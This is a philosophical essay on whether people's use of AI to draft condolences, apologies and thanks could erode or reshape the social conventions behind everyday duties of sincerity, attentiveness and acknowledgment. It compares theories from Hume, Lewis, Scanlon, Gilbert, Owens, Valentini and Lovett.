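# Could widespread AI use change the social conventions behind everyday obligations?

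## Conventions, norms and the duties of everyday communication

People everywhere have customary ways of thanking, apologising, offering condolences, answering letters and listening to one another. Many of these customs carry moral weight, so saying nothing about a friend's bereavement is a moral failing as well as a breach of custom. Yet the customs differ between places and change over time, so the duties that go with them seem to depend partly on what other people do. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write condolence letters, draft apologies, answer messages and take the listener's side of a conversation. Researchers use the term "AI-mediated communication" for messages that such a system writes, edits or suggests on someone's behalf. Whether its widespread use will weaken these duties or change what they require is partly a question about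 human behaviour and partly an ethical one, and people can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other.

Suppose a woman's father dies, and one of his old colleagues sends her a letter that moves her more than any other she receives. Weeks later he mentions that ChatGPT wrote it. He typed in her father's name, the illness and a line about their years in the same office, read the result once and copied it out by hand. She feels let down. Did he wrong her, and if so, what did he owe her that he failed to give?

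In *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, Battisti (2025) concludes that some acts within a relationship are valuable partly because of who performs them, so partners have "authenticity-based obligations" to do certain things personally. In Battisti's example, Jamie uses ChatGPT to make peace with a partner, Kia, and the messages match Jamie's intentions perfectly. Kia may mind even if Jamie mentions ChatGPT from the start, so concealment cannot be the whole problem. Laziness does not explain the objection either, because some people apologise well with hardly any effort and nobody holds it against them. Nor does a lack of care, because an awkward person who turns to ChatGPT for fear of saying the wrong thing may care a great deal about the relationship.

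The method is limited because an explanation that fails in a modified case may still apply in the original one. The colleague may well have been secretive, lazy and indifferent all at once. Still, a task one must do oneself is a good description of what the daughter missed, and it has little to do with machines. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2023), an ethics centre, gives the example of a university that pays a freelancer to express sympathy to its students, and attributes the problem to the author being outside the relationship. A later essay from the Prindle Institute (2025) describes a gesture that also feels hollow even though no computer is involved, in which an executive hears that someone at the office is ill and tells an assistant to send a card.

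*The Bullshit Machines*, an online course about language models, flatly tells readers not to use one for a love note or a condolence letter. But not all recipients object to AI help. In *From Content to Strategy* (2026), an interview study, only a few participants thought it insincere of others to use AI to manage personal communication, and most took it as a sign of effort. One nearly cried with gratitude when she learned that her mother had asked a chatbot how to talk to her. Asking for advice is milder than having AI write the whole letter, and none of the participants had just lost a parent, so the study does not show that the colleague did nothing wrong. But the disagreement may be less about whether people owe each other care than about which acts count as showing it. A group could settle that question in more than one way, and philosophers have a fairly exact account of what it means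 to settle on one.

### What a convention is

The account goes back to *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume wrote that two men who row a boat together do it by convention, "tho' they have never given promises to each other." Each pulls as he does because he expects the other to do his part, and neither minds much what the rhythm is as long as they share it.

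David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), turned the idea into a definition with the help of game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. One of his examples comes from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where for about a decade the telephone system cut off every local call after three minutes. Both parties wanted the connection back. If both rang, each got a busy signal, and if both waited, nothing happened. It mattered little to either of them who did the ringing, so long as exactly one did. With 1 for getting reconnected and 0 for failing, and the original caller's payoff first in each cell, the situation looks like this:

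| | Receiver calls back | Receiver waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Original caller calls back** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Original caller waits** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The two cells with a pair of ones are equilibria because in each, neither person could have done better by changing only their own action. They are equally good, so the two parties can't use the table to decide which one to aim for. Oberlin residents settled on the rule that the original caller rings back. Lewis remarks that the person ringing back could instead have been the receiver, the alphabetically first of the two, or even the older.

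His final definition has five conditions. All of them must be common knowledge in the group, which means that everyone knows they hold, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

1. Almost everyone conforms. In Oberlin nearly every original caller rang back and nearly every receiver waited.
2. Almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform. The receiver keeps her hand off the telephone because she expects it to ring.
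3. Almost everyone has roughly the same preferences about all the possible combinations of actions. Both parties rank the two cells with ones above the two with zeros.
4. Given that almost everyone conforms, almost everyone wants any further person to conform too. Nobody in Oberlin gained from a neighbour who did it the other way. Lewis contrasts a social circle whose members dress alike but would enjoy having a badly dressed minority to sneer at. They have a regularity of dress, and by his definition it is no convention.
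5. There is some other regularity, incompatible with the first, that almost everyone would want any further person to follow if almost everyone already followed it. Had Oberlin's receivers been in the habit of ringing back, residents would have wanted newcomers to learn that instead. This is the condition that makes a convention arbitrary.

A convention can start without a meeting or agreement. Two people reconnect a call, perhaps by luck, and the next time they both do what worked before. Conformity leads people to expect more conformity, and that expectation gives each of them a reason to conform. Lewis describes the result as a system that can keep itself going indefinitely. The convention in Oberlin lasted until the cutoff ended, and nobody let anybody down by dropping it, because the problem it solved no longer existed. Some conventions of letter-writing could disappear in the same way,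 without any loss.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) alters the telephone example so that the person who rings back pays for the call. Waiting while the other rings is now worth 2, and ringing while the other waits is worth 1. There are still two equilibria, but each party prefers a different one, so Lewis's third condition fails. Several of his critics would drop that condition and still call the arrangement a convention. Condolence letters are at least this lopsided, since the writer does the work of comforting the reader. A writer who would rather skip that work whatever everyone else does is not facing a coordination problem, and needs some reason other than convention to write the letter.

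Precedents can also be read in more than one way. Suppose I rang you yesterday, the line went dead and I rang back. If you ring me today and the line goes dead, perhaps I should ring back because I did last time, or perhaps you should because the original caller did. Lewis says that a single precedent cannot settle this, and that people get by because they mostly notice the same analogies. A new technology can make this less likely. An AI-written condolence letter resembles a printed card, which many people send without embarrassment, but it also resembles a letter that a friend helped to word, and the card from the executive's assistant. People who all intend to follow precedent may therefore act differently, depending on which resemblance they notice.

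### How norms differ from conventions

The five conditions don't mention blame, but Lewis thought it would follow anyway. A person who breaks a convention acts against what others want and expect, so they will tend to think badly of him. Lewis concluded that any convention is also a socially enforced norm. Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, answer with the example of imaginary friends who have lunch at Imelda's Inn every Friday at noon. Another place or time would have suited them as well, and each comes because the others do. But these friends loathe binding arrangements. If any of them felt required to turn up, they would stop enjoying the lunches and the lunches would end. They have a convention, and it survives only because none of them is entitled to complain when another stays away.

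Southwood and Eriksson define a social norm as a rule that a significant part of a group accepts. Their test of acceptance, which they borrow from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, requires more than following the rule. Chess players, for example, all move the queen in the same way, but they also criticise a player who moves it wrongly, and they admit that the criticism is fair when they are the ones criticised. Conventions help people to coordinate, whereas norms make people accountable by giving everyone in the group a recognised standing to demand something of the others. Norms also let a group express what it cares about, and one of Southwood and Eriksson's examples is people "for whom death is a sombre and serious business".

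Norms can also exist without conventions. Southwood and Eriksson imagine a Moldova where nearly everyone thinks it wrong to urinate in public swimming pools, feels guilty about doing it and is shocked to catch others, but does it anyway. The rule is a norm there although hardly anyone follows it. It can still be a *social* norm, rather than a purely moral conviction, because people wrongly believe that others refrain and treat this as part of the reason they must refrain too.

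Private use of AI could produce the same pattern fairly easily. Every participant in *From Content to Strategy* had used AI for suggestions about communication, including the few who thought it insincere when others did so. One of those few said that people who did this seemed to be "taking a shortcut" in getting to know her. A handful of interviews cannot show how common this is. But as long as people use AI to draft messages in private, a norm against it could last for years after people had stopped following it, then disappear quickly once everybody learned what others had been doing.

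The distinction also helps with an old objection to Lewis. Gilbert, who treats a convention as a rule that people jointly accept, suggested that a social circle might still have a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties even if few members still send them. Lewis must deny this because he requires almost everyone to conform. In Southwood and Eriksson's terms, the convention has gone but the norm remains, though probably not for long if the whole circle knows that the notes have stopped.

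Even so, norms often grow out of conventions. People make plans around a pattern and so gain a stake in it, and those who keep taking part signal that others may count on them. Sometimes habit is enough to produce a norm. Southwood and Eriksson give the example of black clothes at funerals, which had no meaning in themselves until they became familiar.

### When a duty exists

A moral obligation, or duty, is something a person morally must do, so failing to do it without an excuse is wrong and not just surprising. A group's norms are weak evidence of moral obligations. Racist rules, for example, have been norms that many people were ready to enforce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that breaking a convention of etiquette or fashion need not be immoral.

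A duty can also exist without a group recognising it. Southwood and Eriksson separate the rules that people accept from principles that are valid whether or not anyone accepts them. The best reason for this distinction is that groups make moral mistakes. If duties existed only when a group accepted them, the first abolitionist in a slaveholding town would have been wrong by definition until enough neighbours agreed. Slaveholders' duties to the people they enslaved depended on what they were doing to those people, and local opinion could not cancel those duties. Some philosophers, including Gilbert Harman, think that moral truths come from social convention and hold only relative to one. Even on that view, a group could misjudge what its own principles require.

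So there are duties that no convention can abolish. Other duties are convention-dependent, meaning that they would not exist, or would require something different, if the convention were different. Southwood and Eriksson observe that once Australians all drive on the left, driving on the right means deliberately risking an accident. Drivers had a duty not to endanger others before there was any convention, but the convention determines what they must do to fulfil it. Philosophers have long disputed how conventions come to bind people in this way.

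In the driving case, the *point* of the duty is other people's safety, and its *form*, the act that the community counts as fulfilling it, is keeping left. The later Prindle Institute essay suggests that the point of condolence is to affirm that someone's struggle deserves notice, which the sender of a sympathy card does by choosing to acknowledge it rather than stay silent. A letter in the sender's own words is one form, and a visit, a printed card or a casserole might be others. The comparison with driving may fail, though, because either side of the road is equally safe if everyone keeps to it. It is far from obvious that a letter that took ten seconds can serve the point of condolence as well as one that took an evening, even in a society that had agreed to treat them alike.

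AI seems most likely to affect three duties of this sort. *Sincerity* is expressing only what one believes, feels or intends. *Attentiveness* is giving another person one's own attention when it is due, for example by listening or reading. *Personal acknowledgment* is recognising what another person has done, suffered or said, and doing so oneself, as in thanks, condolence, apology or a reply. The colleague's letter shows that someone can fulfil one of these duties without fulfilling another. He may have been sincere, if he read the draft and meant every sentence, though copying it out by hand suggested to her that the words were his. He gave her father very little attention. It is harder to say whether he personally acknowledged her loss, because he did sign the letter, and signing a printed card is usually enough. The daughter has duties too. If she had let an AI system summarise her forty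 letters and answer them all, some of the writers would have had reason to complain.

### What could change, and how anyone could tell

If AI use becomes widespread, any of these duties might *erode*, meaning that people stop recognising it or it stops binding them, and nothing replaces it. For example, letters of condolence might become so easy to produce that nobody bothers to send or read them, and no one offers the bereaved anything else. A duty might instead *change form*, so that its purpose survives but a different act counts as fulfilling it. People might come to expect a visit instead of a letter, or accept an AI draft that the sender has checked and signed.

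Concepts can change along with the form. Mechanical ventilators let doctors keep a body functioning after the brain had stopped, and medicine adopted a new concept, "brain death." *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025) uses this example to argue that technology often changes morality through such concepts. AI could similarly stretch the meaning of "writing to someone" and "in my own words." An argument about whether the colleague really wrote to the daughter would then be partly about what counts as writing.

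A *new duty* could also appear. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, give the example of the mobile phone. When people had only a wired telephone at home, they couldn't be reached while they were out and didn't need an excuse. Now people with mobile phones who choose not to answer find themselves explaining why. For AI, the most likely new duty is disclosure, meaning telling the recipient that AI helped write a message. Several of these changes could happen together, in different duties or in different parts of a society.

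A claim that AI is changing our obligations can mean that people behave differently, that they hold different beliefs about what they must do, or that what they must do has itself changed. Danaher and Sætra discuss only beliefs and behaviour, and leave open whether moral truth ever varies. Much public argument is less careful and infers the last of these claims from the first. This is a mistake because behaviour is a poor guide even to what people think they owe. The imaginary Moldovans break the rule about swimming pools all the time but still believe they must keep it. Conversely, people may go on writing letters out of habit long after they have stopped thinking they have to.

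The best evidence about behaviour comes from field studies of phones and messaging and from observation of AI in actual use. However, a count of AI-written messages does not show whether the senders felt guilty. Evidence of beliefs about duty comes from surveys, public disputes and old etiquette books, where people blame, excuse and make demands. Etiquette writers wanted to correct their readers, though, so their books are unreliable evidence of what the readers did, and people who answer a survey may condemn what they do themselves. Experiments on AI-written messages mostly record how recipients react, and a recipient can feel disappointed without thinking that anyone has wronged her. Formal models and laboratory games can show under what assumptions a convention would hold or collapse, but other research is needed to test whether those assumptions are true of letters and apologies.

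None of this can settle by itself whether a duty has changed. That takes moral argument, which needs facts as premises when the duty depends on a convention. Suppose the colleague had to write the letter himself only because people in his community treated a self-written letter as the way to acknowledge a death. If surveys and disputes showed that they no longer did, he would not have to write it himself, although he might still owe the daughter some other acknowledgment. Ordinary research can establish what the community's convention is, but whether the convention was the only reason for his duty is a question for moral philosophy. Someone who thinks the daughter had a right to an hour of his attention, whatever the convention, will say that it was not.

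## How a convention can create a moral obligation

Suppose that among Tom's friends, guests send their host a thank-you letter after a weekend's stay. Nadia stays with Tom for two nights, and he cooks for her, gives her his bed and drives her to the train. She thanks him warmly on the platform, which would be enough elsewhere, but she doesn't send a letter. Has she wronged him, or only done something unusual?

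Nadia was grateful and said so. If she also owes Tom a letter, the custom must be part of the reason. It isn't obvious how it could be, since many customs create no duties. Philosophers have offered several explanations, with different implications for Nadia's duty if the friends lost interest in letters.

### Conventions as facts

The simplest answer is that the custom has no moral force of its own. Everyone should avoid hurting other people for no reason, wherever they live. Because guests here write, Tom will take silence as a sign that Nadia was bored or didn't notice the trouble he took. Her silence would therefore hurt him for no reason, so she should write. In this argument, the custom matters only because it affects how Tom feels. Valentini, in *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, calls this the "deflationary view" and rejects it, though she suspects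 that many moral philosophers hold it without saying so. Monti (2023), in *Are There Any Conventional Obligations?*, makes a similar but more general argument that a convention can oblige me to do one thing only if I already have an obligation, independent of the convention, to do something else.

Valentini argues that familiar moral principles can't explain all of our duties to follow social norms. She considers three such principles in her book *Morality and Socially Constructed Norms* (2023), which she summarises in *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?* (2024): don't expose others to harm, honour their legitimate expectations, and don't free-ride on their cooperation. Stopping at a red light on an empty road at night protects nobody, and a waiter who knows that a customer never tips doesn't expect a tip, yet the norms still apply to the driver and the customer.

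In Valentini's best example, you leave your barbecue outside your tent at a campsite and go out for the day. The Rossi family cook a feast on it, clean it and put it back, and you never find out. The Rossis are better off and you are no worse off. A society could also have had a morally acceptable rule that let neighbours borrow idle barbecues. If the Rossis still did something wrong, as Valentini assumes, then the existing property norm seems to be what made it wrong.

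This is less decisive than it looks. Lovett (2025), in *The Fair Share Theory of Conventional Normativity*, also rejects the deflationary view, but thinks that people have an interest in controlling what happens to their things, and that the Rossis set back that interest whether or not you noticed. A defender of the deflationary view can agree. The property norm settles which things are yours, and a general principle requires others to respect your control over them. Lovett also argues that the view can't explain why duties vary between countries, since "Moral reality is not made of different stuff in Nanjing and Newcastle." But we would expect duties to vary if the same principles apply everywhere and the facts differ.

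Klosko (2024) defends a modified version in *Political Obligations and Respect for Social Norms*. Moral principles don't settle many details, such as exactly what counts as property, so the state has to settle them and citizens have reason to set their own judgment aside. A driver may rightly stop at the empty crossing because deferring is generally wise, even though the law itself adds no moral force. No authority decides what guests owe, but Nadia is in a slightly similar position. She can't be sure how Tom took her thanks at the station, and following the custom saves her from guessing.

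A harder case for the deflationary view is a guest who never writes. If Tom has long known this about Nadia, he learns nothing from her silence and it hurts him very little, so on this view she seems to have no duty to write. Her repeated rudeness would have freed her from the duty. Some people will accept that, but anyone who thinks she still owes Tom a letter needs another explanation.

### Promises and established practices

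Hume gave conventions a larger role, and promising was one of his main examples. In the *Treatise* he argues that a promise would mean nothing, and create no duty, among people who had no convention of promising. He imagines two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each needs the other's help, but whoever gets help first has no reason to return it, so neither helps and both lose their harvests. People solve this problem by adopting a form of words for promising and refusing to trust anyone who uses it and then doesn't do what they promised. At first only self-interest makes them keep their word. Later they see how much everybody gains from the practice and come to disapprove of promise-breaking in itself. For Hume, this disapproval adds a moral obligation to the one based on self-interest.

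T. M. Scanlon objected that such accounts misidentify the victim. If breaking a promise to you were wrong because it abused a practice that benefits everyone, I would wrong everyone equally, yet you have a complaint that others lack. Scanlon's own explanation does not depend on a practice. In his example, two strangers stand on opposite banks of a river, each with the other's weapon at his feet. They share no custom of promising, but one conveys that he will return the weapon he has if the other does so first. If he gets his own weapon back and walks away without returning the other's, he wrongs the other man because he deliberately gave an assurance that he knew the man wanted.

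Nadia never assured Tom of anything, so this doesn't settle whether she owes him the letter. But Scanlon thought some other duties depend on what he called established practices. Suppose an activity needs some rule, several rules would serve, nobody could reasonably reject any of them, and people generally accept one. Then it is wrong to break the accepted rule merely because it suits you. Property fits this description well. Hospitality fits it less well, because it may not need a rule about thanks, and guests might do fine by each thanking in their own way. If it does need one, perhaps because hosts can't otherwise tell gratitude from good manners, then being busy is not a good enough excuse for Nadia.

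Other philosophers have tried to save the idea that the practice itself creates the duty. As Lovett describes the view in Melenovsky's *Promises Practices and Reciprocity* (2014), people who keep a sufficiently just practice going by following its rules gain a claim on others to follow them too. On this view, Tom has a claim to a letter from Nadia because he has written to all his own hosts. Lovett replies that on one reading this would make even pointless rules binding, such as the 100-millilitre limit on liquids in hand luggage.

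Nieswandt (2024), in *Must I Honor Your Convictions?*, distinguishes the reason for having a rule from the reason for following it in a particular case. Football has an offside rule because the rule makes the game livelier. But a referee disallows a goal because the player was offside, and would be right to do so even if the goal would have improved the match. In Nieswandt's view, all rights and duties that exist by convention work like this. Inside the practice, the rule is the only justification. The point of the practice matters when people decide whether to have it or change it. On this view, Nadia should write because guests write, and she would be confused to ask whether this particular letter will do any good.

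Valentini answered that the footballer is morally bound because he agreed to play, whereas drivers should stop at red lights for safety, which is also why the rule exists. Nieswandt replies that Valentini has explained the two examples in unrelated ways. That is fair, but both explanations may be true. Nieswandt's view also has a practical difficulty, because someone in a practice that has lost its point could still have obligations under it until the group changed the rules.

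### Joint commitment

For Gilbert, the obligation comes from a joint commitment. People make one when they let one another know that they are ready to commit themselves together, and all of them know this. Two people who set out on a walk together have made a joint commitment, so neither may turn off down a side road without a word. No party can cancel the commitment alone, so each owes it to the others to do their part, and each may demand that the others do theirs. On Gilbert's account, a social rule is a joint commitment to accept a requirement. If Nadia and her friends have such a rule about letters, she owes the letter to every member of the circle.

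Valentini doubts that whole societies have joint commitments. If someone accused her of breaking a joint commitment by jumping a queue, she wouldn't know what commitment they meant. She also finds it strange to say that a queue-jumper violates the rights of everyone in the country who believes in queuing, including people at home in bed. Both objections are weaker when applied to a small circle whose members have spent years thanking each other and remarking on those who don't.

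Another objection, which applies to small groups too, is that joint commitments create a kind of obligation distinct from moral obligation. This follows from Gilbert's claim that they bind even the members of a criminal gang, although moral demands outweigh the obligation. Nadia could accept that she has this kind of obligation and still ask whether ignoring it would be immoral. Gilbert's account yields a moral duty only if we add that people morally ought to keep their joint commitments, at least the harmless ones.

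### Obligations that are good to have

Owens, in *Bound by Convention* (2022), starts from the idea that it can be good for people to owe each other things. He thinks some social rules bind us partly because our social world would be poorer without them. His subjects include hospitality, family life, property and games. Testini (2025), in *When in Rome…*, reports Owens's example of a father helping his daughter. A loving father doesn't help because he must, yet his daughter usually needs his help to be a matter of loyalty, something he is obliged to give. Owens calls the interest in having such obligations a "normative interest".

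In outline, the argument is that certain relationships consist partly of obligations, and that people's lives go better for having these relationships. Rules that one person invents in private are too thin and unstable to sustain them, so the obligations need social recognition. A socially recognised rule binds people when it serves their interest in having such relationships. A review of Owens's earlier book, *Shaping the Normative Landscape*, quotes him as saying that involvements such as hospitality "open up new possibilities of wronging and close down others". As Nadia's host, Tom can't complain that she is in his kitchen at midnight, but he can complain if she leaves without a word. On this account, he has an interest in being a host, to whom a guest owes something, rather than just someone who provides free lodging.

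The letter may not be better for being owed, since people often value thanks more when nobody had to give them. Valentini raises a more general objection. As Testini explains it, she grants that Owens's theory fits the cases but asks how we could have a duty to do something just because it furthers what is good for us. Playing the piano might be good for Nadia, and lessons would help her do it, but she has no duty to take any.

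Owens answers that the problem comes from too narrow an idea of a reason. A reason can be something that makes sense of an action, as loyalty makes sense of staying with a losing team, even if it isn't a step in a valid argument. He used the same idea in an earlier article, *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, where he argues that a binding promise makes sense of keeping it and of disregarding many of the considerations against doing so. Someone who has promised to come on holiday with you should still take a moderately serious injury into account, but not everything that counts against going. Similarly, the value of having rules about hospitality makes sense of Nadia writing simply because that is what guests do.

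Testini thinks this proves too little. Some reasons justify an act without requiring it. Wanting to make a stranger happy is a good reason to spend an afternoon helping him, but no number of such reasons makes helping him compulsory. Likewise, the value of hospitality may make it sensible for Nadia to accept the custom without making it wrong for her to reject it. Testini then compares two tourists who wear shoes in a Hindu temple. One despises the local rules, and the other accepts them but is absent-minded. If only people who accept a rule can violate it, the absent-minded tourist deserves more blame than the contemptuous one, when it should be the reverse.

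Owens has a partial defence, because he says explicitly that family obligations apply to people who never chose them, so he doesn't intend a rule to bind only those who choose to be bound. Testini replies that nothing in the theory entitles Owens to say so. But Testini's contrast between justifying and requiring is limited, because facts about people's good can sometimes ground duties. A drowning child's need, for example, plainly requires a passer-by to help. The difficulty for Owens is that most hosts' interest in having obliged guests probably isn't weighty enough to ground a duty.

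### Respect for other people's commitments

Valentini instead tries to derive the duty from a principle most people already accept, that we should respect one another as agents.

1. Everyone has a duty to respect other people's commitments, provided that the commitments are authentic and morally permissible and that respecting them isn't too costly. Weightier considerations can override this duty.
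2. A social norm exists because enough people are committed to having everyone follow it, so someone who breaks the norm fails to respect those people's commitments.
3. Therefore, within the same limits, everyone has a duty to follow the norm.

A commitment here is an intention robust enough to survive some inconvenience. People who stop supporting queuing whenever they are at the back don't really have one. A commitment is authentic if the person would keep it on reflection, even without the threat of punishment or disapproval. This may exclude norms under which women feed their husbands and sons before themselves, because women may support them only under oppressive conditions. A commitment to keeping castes apart is impermissible however sincerely people hold it. The proviso about cost means that I needn't give half my time to help a friend build his house.

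Nadia's case passes easily because the custom is harmless, a letter takes a quarter of an hour, and the friends would presumably stand by the custom if they thought about it. She should write out of respect for how they want to live together. The duty is weak, since its strength depends on how central the commitment is to people's lives, and thank-you letters are central to few people's lives.

Testini suggests repairing the theory by requiring that enough people also *want* the norm to be a general standard. Valentini had rejected this requirement, giving the example of Luigi, a Catholic who is committed to Sunday Mass but finds it boring and doesn't want to go. Testini points out that Luigi must still want a world in which people go. He admits that the change makes little difference to the theory.

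Nieswandt and Lovett argue against the first premise. Nieswandt imagines a neighbour who parades down the street each morning wearing only a flag and would like passers-by to stand to attention. He is sincere, his cause is permissible and standing still takes almost no effort, yet Nieswandt thinks passers-by have no duty to do it. Lovett imagines that all of France becomes committed to having Londoners play rock-paper-scissors for seats on the bus. He thinks Londoners would not have even a slight duty to play.

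These examples are a problem for Valentini because they suggest that whose commitments count depends on something other than commitment. Lovett thinks it depends on social norms. Because of a norm, you may set the dress code at your own wedding but not choose what your friends wear on an ordinary Tuesday. If Lovett is right, Valentini has the order of explanation backwards, since a norm would have to be in force before the commitments behind it could oblige us.

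Nieswandt also finds the provisos too flexible. Standing for a national anthem takes no effort, but a pacifist may think it a serious betrayal of principle. Valentini could count this as a large burden or a small one, and Nieswandt concludes that Valentini's principle comes close to requiring people to do what those around them consider polite unless they mind too much.

Klosko objects that the resulting duties are too weak. Laws can require people to hand over much of their income or risk their lives in a war, and respect for fellow citizens' commitments can't support demands like that. Valentini accepts that most of the force of such duties comes from elsewhere. Klosko replies that the deflationary view then explains nearly all of their force. A weak duty seems about right for a thank-you letter. It seems too weak for condolences, where a friend's silence may do serious harm, but that harm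 could explain why the duty is stronger.

### Doing a fair share

Lovett doubts that norms express people's agency. He cites an experiment by Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello in which three-year-olds watched an adult push a block across a table with a bat. When a puppet then moved the block by tilting the table, the children told it off. Lovett argues that people absorb norms much as they absorb a language, so the commitments behind norms are usually too unreflective to deserve much respect in themselves.

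His own theory starts from duties that people have together. If a stranger is trapped under a log that takes five people to lift, and exactly five are nearby, none of them has a duty to lift it alone, but together they have a duty to do so. Societies have many such collective obligations, including paying workers enough and caring for children. These obligations are hard to meet because people are selfish and can't easily predict what others will do. Norms solve both problems, since people readily adopt the rules around them and expect others to do the same. So a society should maintain norms that help it meet its collective obligations, and each member should do a fair share of maintaining them by treating them as standards for themselves and others.

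On this theory, unlike Valentini's, pointless rules carry no moral weight. Lovett thinks fewer rules are pointless than one might suppose. Standing for grace at an Oxford college, for example, can strengthen the group, as other rituals do. But nobody has to help run a neighbourhood radio station just because the neighbours have set one up, since relieving mild boredom isn't a serious enough goal. Thank-you letters fall between these cases. They may keep people willing to host one another, but Lovett admits to having no general account of how serious a goal must be.

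A fair-share theory also has trouble with the question Scanlon raised about promises. If Nadia fails to do her share, she seems to wrong everyone who has the collective obligation, and Tom no more than the rest. This was Owens's main objection to such theories. Lovett answers that we owe it to people not to cause them foreseeable harm by acting wrongly. A drunk driver wrongs everyone on the road by putting them at risk, but wrongs the person he hits more seriously. By the same reasoning, Nadia wrongs Tom in particular, provided the missing letter harms his interests.

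Lovett argues that a tax cheat hasn't done his share, even if nobody ever catches him and his cheating does nothing to weaken the norm of paying taxes. In Lovett's view, the cheat's share was to make the norm his own standard, and nobody who had done so would cheat in private. If Nadia has ChatGPT write her letter to Tom and he never suspects, she is like the tax cheat only if the friends' norm is that guests write the letter themselves. If the norm requires only that a letter arrive, she has followed it.

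### When the custom loses support

Support for a custom can fail in more than one way. The friends might stop writing but still think guests should, and feel guilty about it. Or they might keep writing, from habit or because a chatbot makes it effortless, after everyone has stopped thinking guests must. The table shows what each account seems to imply for Nadia. These are mostly inferences, because the philosophers have said much more about customs that people still support.

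| Account | Friends stop writing but think guests should | Friends still write but don't think guests must | What disappears with the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflationary view | Lasts only if silence would still hurt Tom | Lasts while Tom would take silence as a slight | The good that letters did |
| Hume | Lapses once the practice stops being useful | Self-interest may remain, but the moral duty goes | A useful practice |
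| Scanlon | Lasts while people generally accept the rule | Lapses | Little, if another acceptable rule takes over |
| Gilbert | Lasts | Lasts until the friends release one another | Each friend's right to a letter |
| Owens | Lasts while people recognise the rule | Lapses | One way of being host and guest |
| Valentini | Lasts | Lapses, because only a habit is left | No claim that anyone still has |
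| Lovett | Lasts if the likely replacement would be worse | Lapses, perhaps leaving a duty to help set up a good norm | Progress towards a shared moral goal, if nothing as good replaces it |

On almost all of these accounts, a change in behaviour doesn't end the duty at once, because a norm can outlast the behaviour. On Valentini's account, though, ten years without letters might end it. If the friends never write and do nothing to change that, they can hardly have the robust intention that Valentini requires, even if they say letters are nice.

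The opposite case, in which the letters keep coming, is harder for the people involved to recognise. Valentini doesn't count someone as a supporter of a norm if they follow it only out of respect for others who care about it. Suppose every guest in the circle writes for this reason, and every host finds the letters slightly tedious. Then the norm has no supporters, and on her account there is nothing to respect. The deflationary view leads to the same conclusion, since no host would mind not getting a letter. But Nadia can't tell this from the letters, so she may reasonably keep writing them until someone admits to finding them tedious.

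Only Gilbert's account makes the duty depend on common consent, and it is the least plausible account in this case. If all the friends had privately stopped caring about the letters, it would be odd to insist that Nadia still owed each of them one because they had never discussed it.

The accounts differ more about whether the friends would lose anything. For Valentini, once nobody is committed to the custom, letting it disappear disrespects nobody. Letters may have been good in other ways, but her theory gives no reason to keep them. Owens's view gives the clearest reason to regret the loss. Healey notes that, on this view, a normative interest can ground a wrong only where a suitable convention exists. Once the convention is gone, Tom's guests no longer wrong him by their silence, but he may still have the interest it served, and so be worse off.

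Lovett would compare the custom with whatever is likely to replace it. If guests began to ring their hosts the next day instead, the duty would have changed form and perhaps nobody would be worse off. If nothing replaced it and people became less willing to have each other to stay, that would be erosion. Under Lovett's theory, the friends could then have a duty to defend the old custom or start another, provided that hospitality is a serious enough goal. None of the other theories implies as readily that people have a duty to rescue a custom that is being abandoned.

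On several of these accounts, the first guest to stop writing does wrong, because the norm is still in force, while the last to stop does nothing wrong. A duty could therefore disappear through a series of small wrongs. It could also disappear without anyone doing wrong. If Nadia owes the letter to Tom, he can tell her not to bother writing. On Gilbert's and Lovett's accounts he can't waive the duty alone, because she owes it to other people too. But if enough hosts tell their guests not to write, there will soon be no norm for those other people to defend.

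## How much of sincerity, attention and acknowledgment is conventional

Nadia's letter was easy to trace to a custom, because guests elsewhere don't send such letters and nobody thinks them ungrateful. Sincerity, acknowledgment and attentiveness seem less dependent on custom. It is hard to imagine a country where friends may freely deceive one another, or where nobody minds talking to someone who isn't listening. But some gestures that show respect in one country mean nothing in another. We can find out how much of each duty is conventional by imagining a different convention, or none, and asking what people would still owe.

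### Sincerity

Lewis thought that language rests on a convention. In his theory, a language pairs each sentence with the circumstances in which it is true, and infinitely many pairings are possible. He thought a group uses one pairing and not another because of a convention of truthfulness and trust. Speakers try not to say things that are false in the group's language, hearers believe what they are told, and both keep this up because they want to communicate. In his simplest example, a sexton tells Paul Revere how the British soldiers are coming by hanging one lantern in the belfry for land or two for sea, though the opposite code would have worked just as well.

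Lewis's definition of a convention had covered only actions, so he had to widen it to include trust. Believing someone is not an action, and whether I should believe you depends little on what I want. He therefore replaced the condition about people's preferences with one about reasons. The expectation that others will conform must give each person a good reason to conform, and for a hearer that reason can be evidence.

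This doesn't show that honesty is a convention like driving on the left, because the alternative to being truthful in English is being truthful in another language, not lying. If the sexton hung lanterns at random, Revere would stop looking at the belfry. If he always hung the wrong number, Revere would eventually read the code backwards, and the sexton would be telling him the truth again. Convention settles what the lanterns mean, but it doesn't follow that convention is what makes it wrong to mislead Revere.

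Lewis's convention may not be enough to keep people honest. Critics including Wayne Davis and Bernard Williams doubt that speakers are generally truthful or that hearers generally trust them. Even if they are, a person who wants others to believe something false has a reason to lie. Almost every driver wants to avoid a collision, so the rule of the road needs little enforcement, whereas a liar does best when everyone else is honest. Would-be liars must therefore have some reason to tell the truth other than the wish to coordinate. Stokke's book *Lying and Insincerity* starts from Lewis's convention and studies the many ways speakers can be insincere despite it.

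For Owens, the duty to be truthful might be partly conventional. *Bound by Convention* places truthfulness among "social forms", together with competitions, the family and private property. Owens defends the general view that being bound by a convention can be valuable for its own sake. This suggests that people gain something from owing each other the truth, beyond the information they get, and that the duty could weaken if people stopped recognising it.

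The opposing view is that deceiving someone is wrong whatever the custom. Suppose a walker who wants a beach to himself drags a branch across the path so that the next person will think a tree has come down. He says nothing, and there is no convention about branches. If that person turns back, she still has a complaint against him, as she would in any society. Scanlon's example of two armed strangers who had no practice of promising supports the same conclusion.

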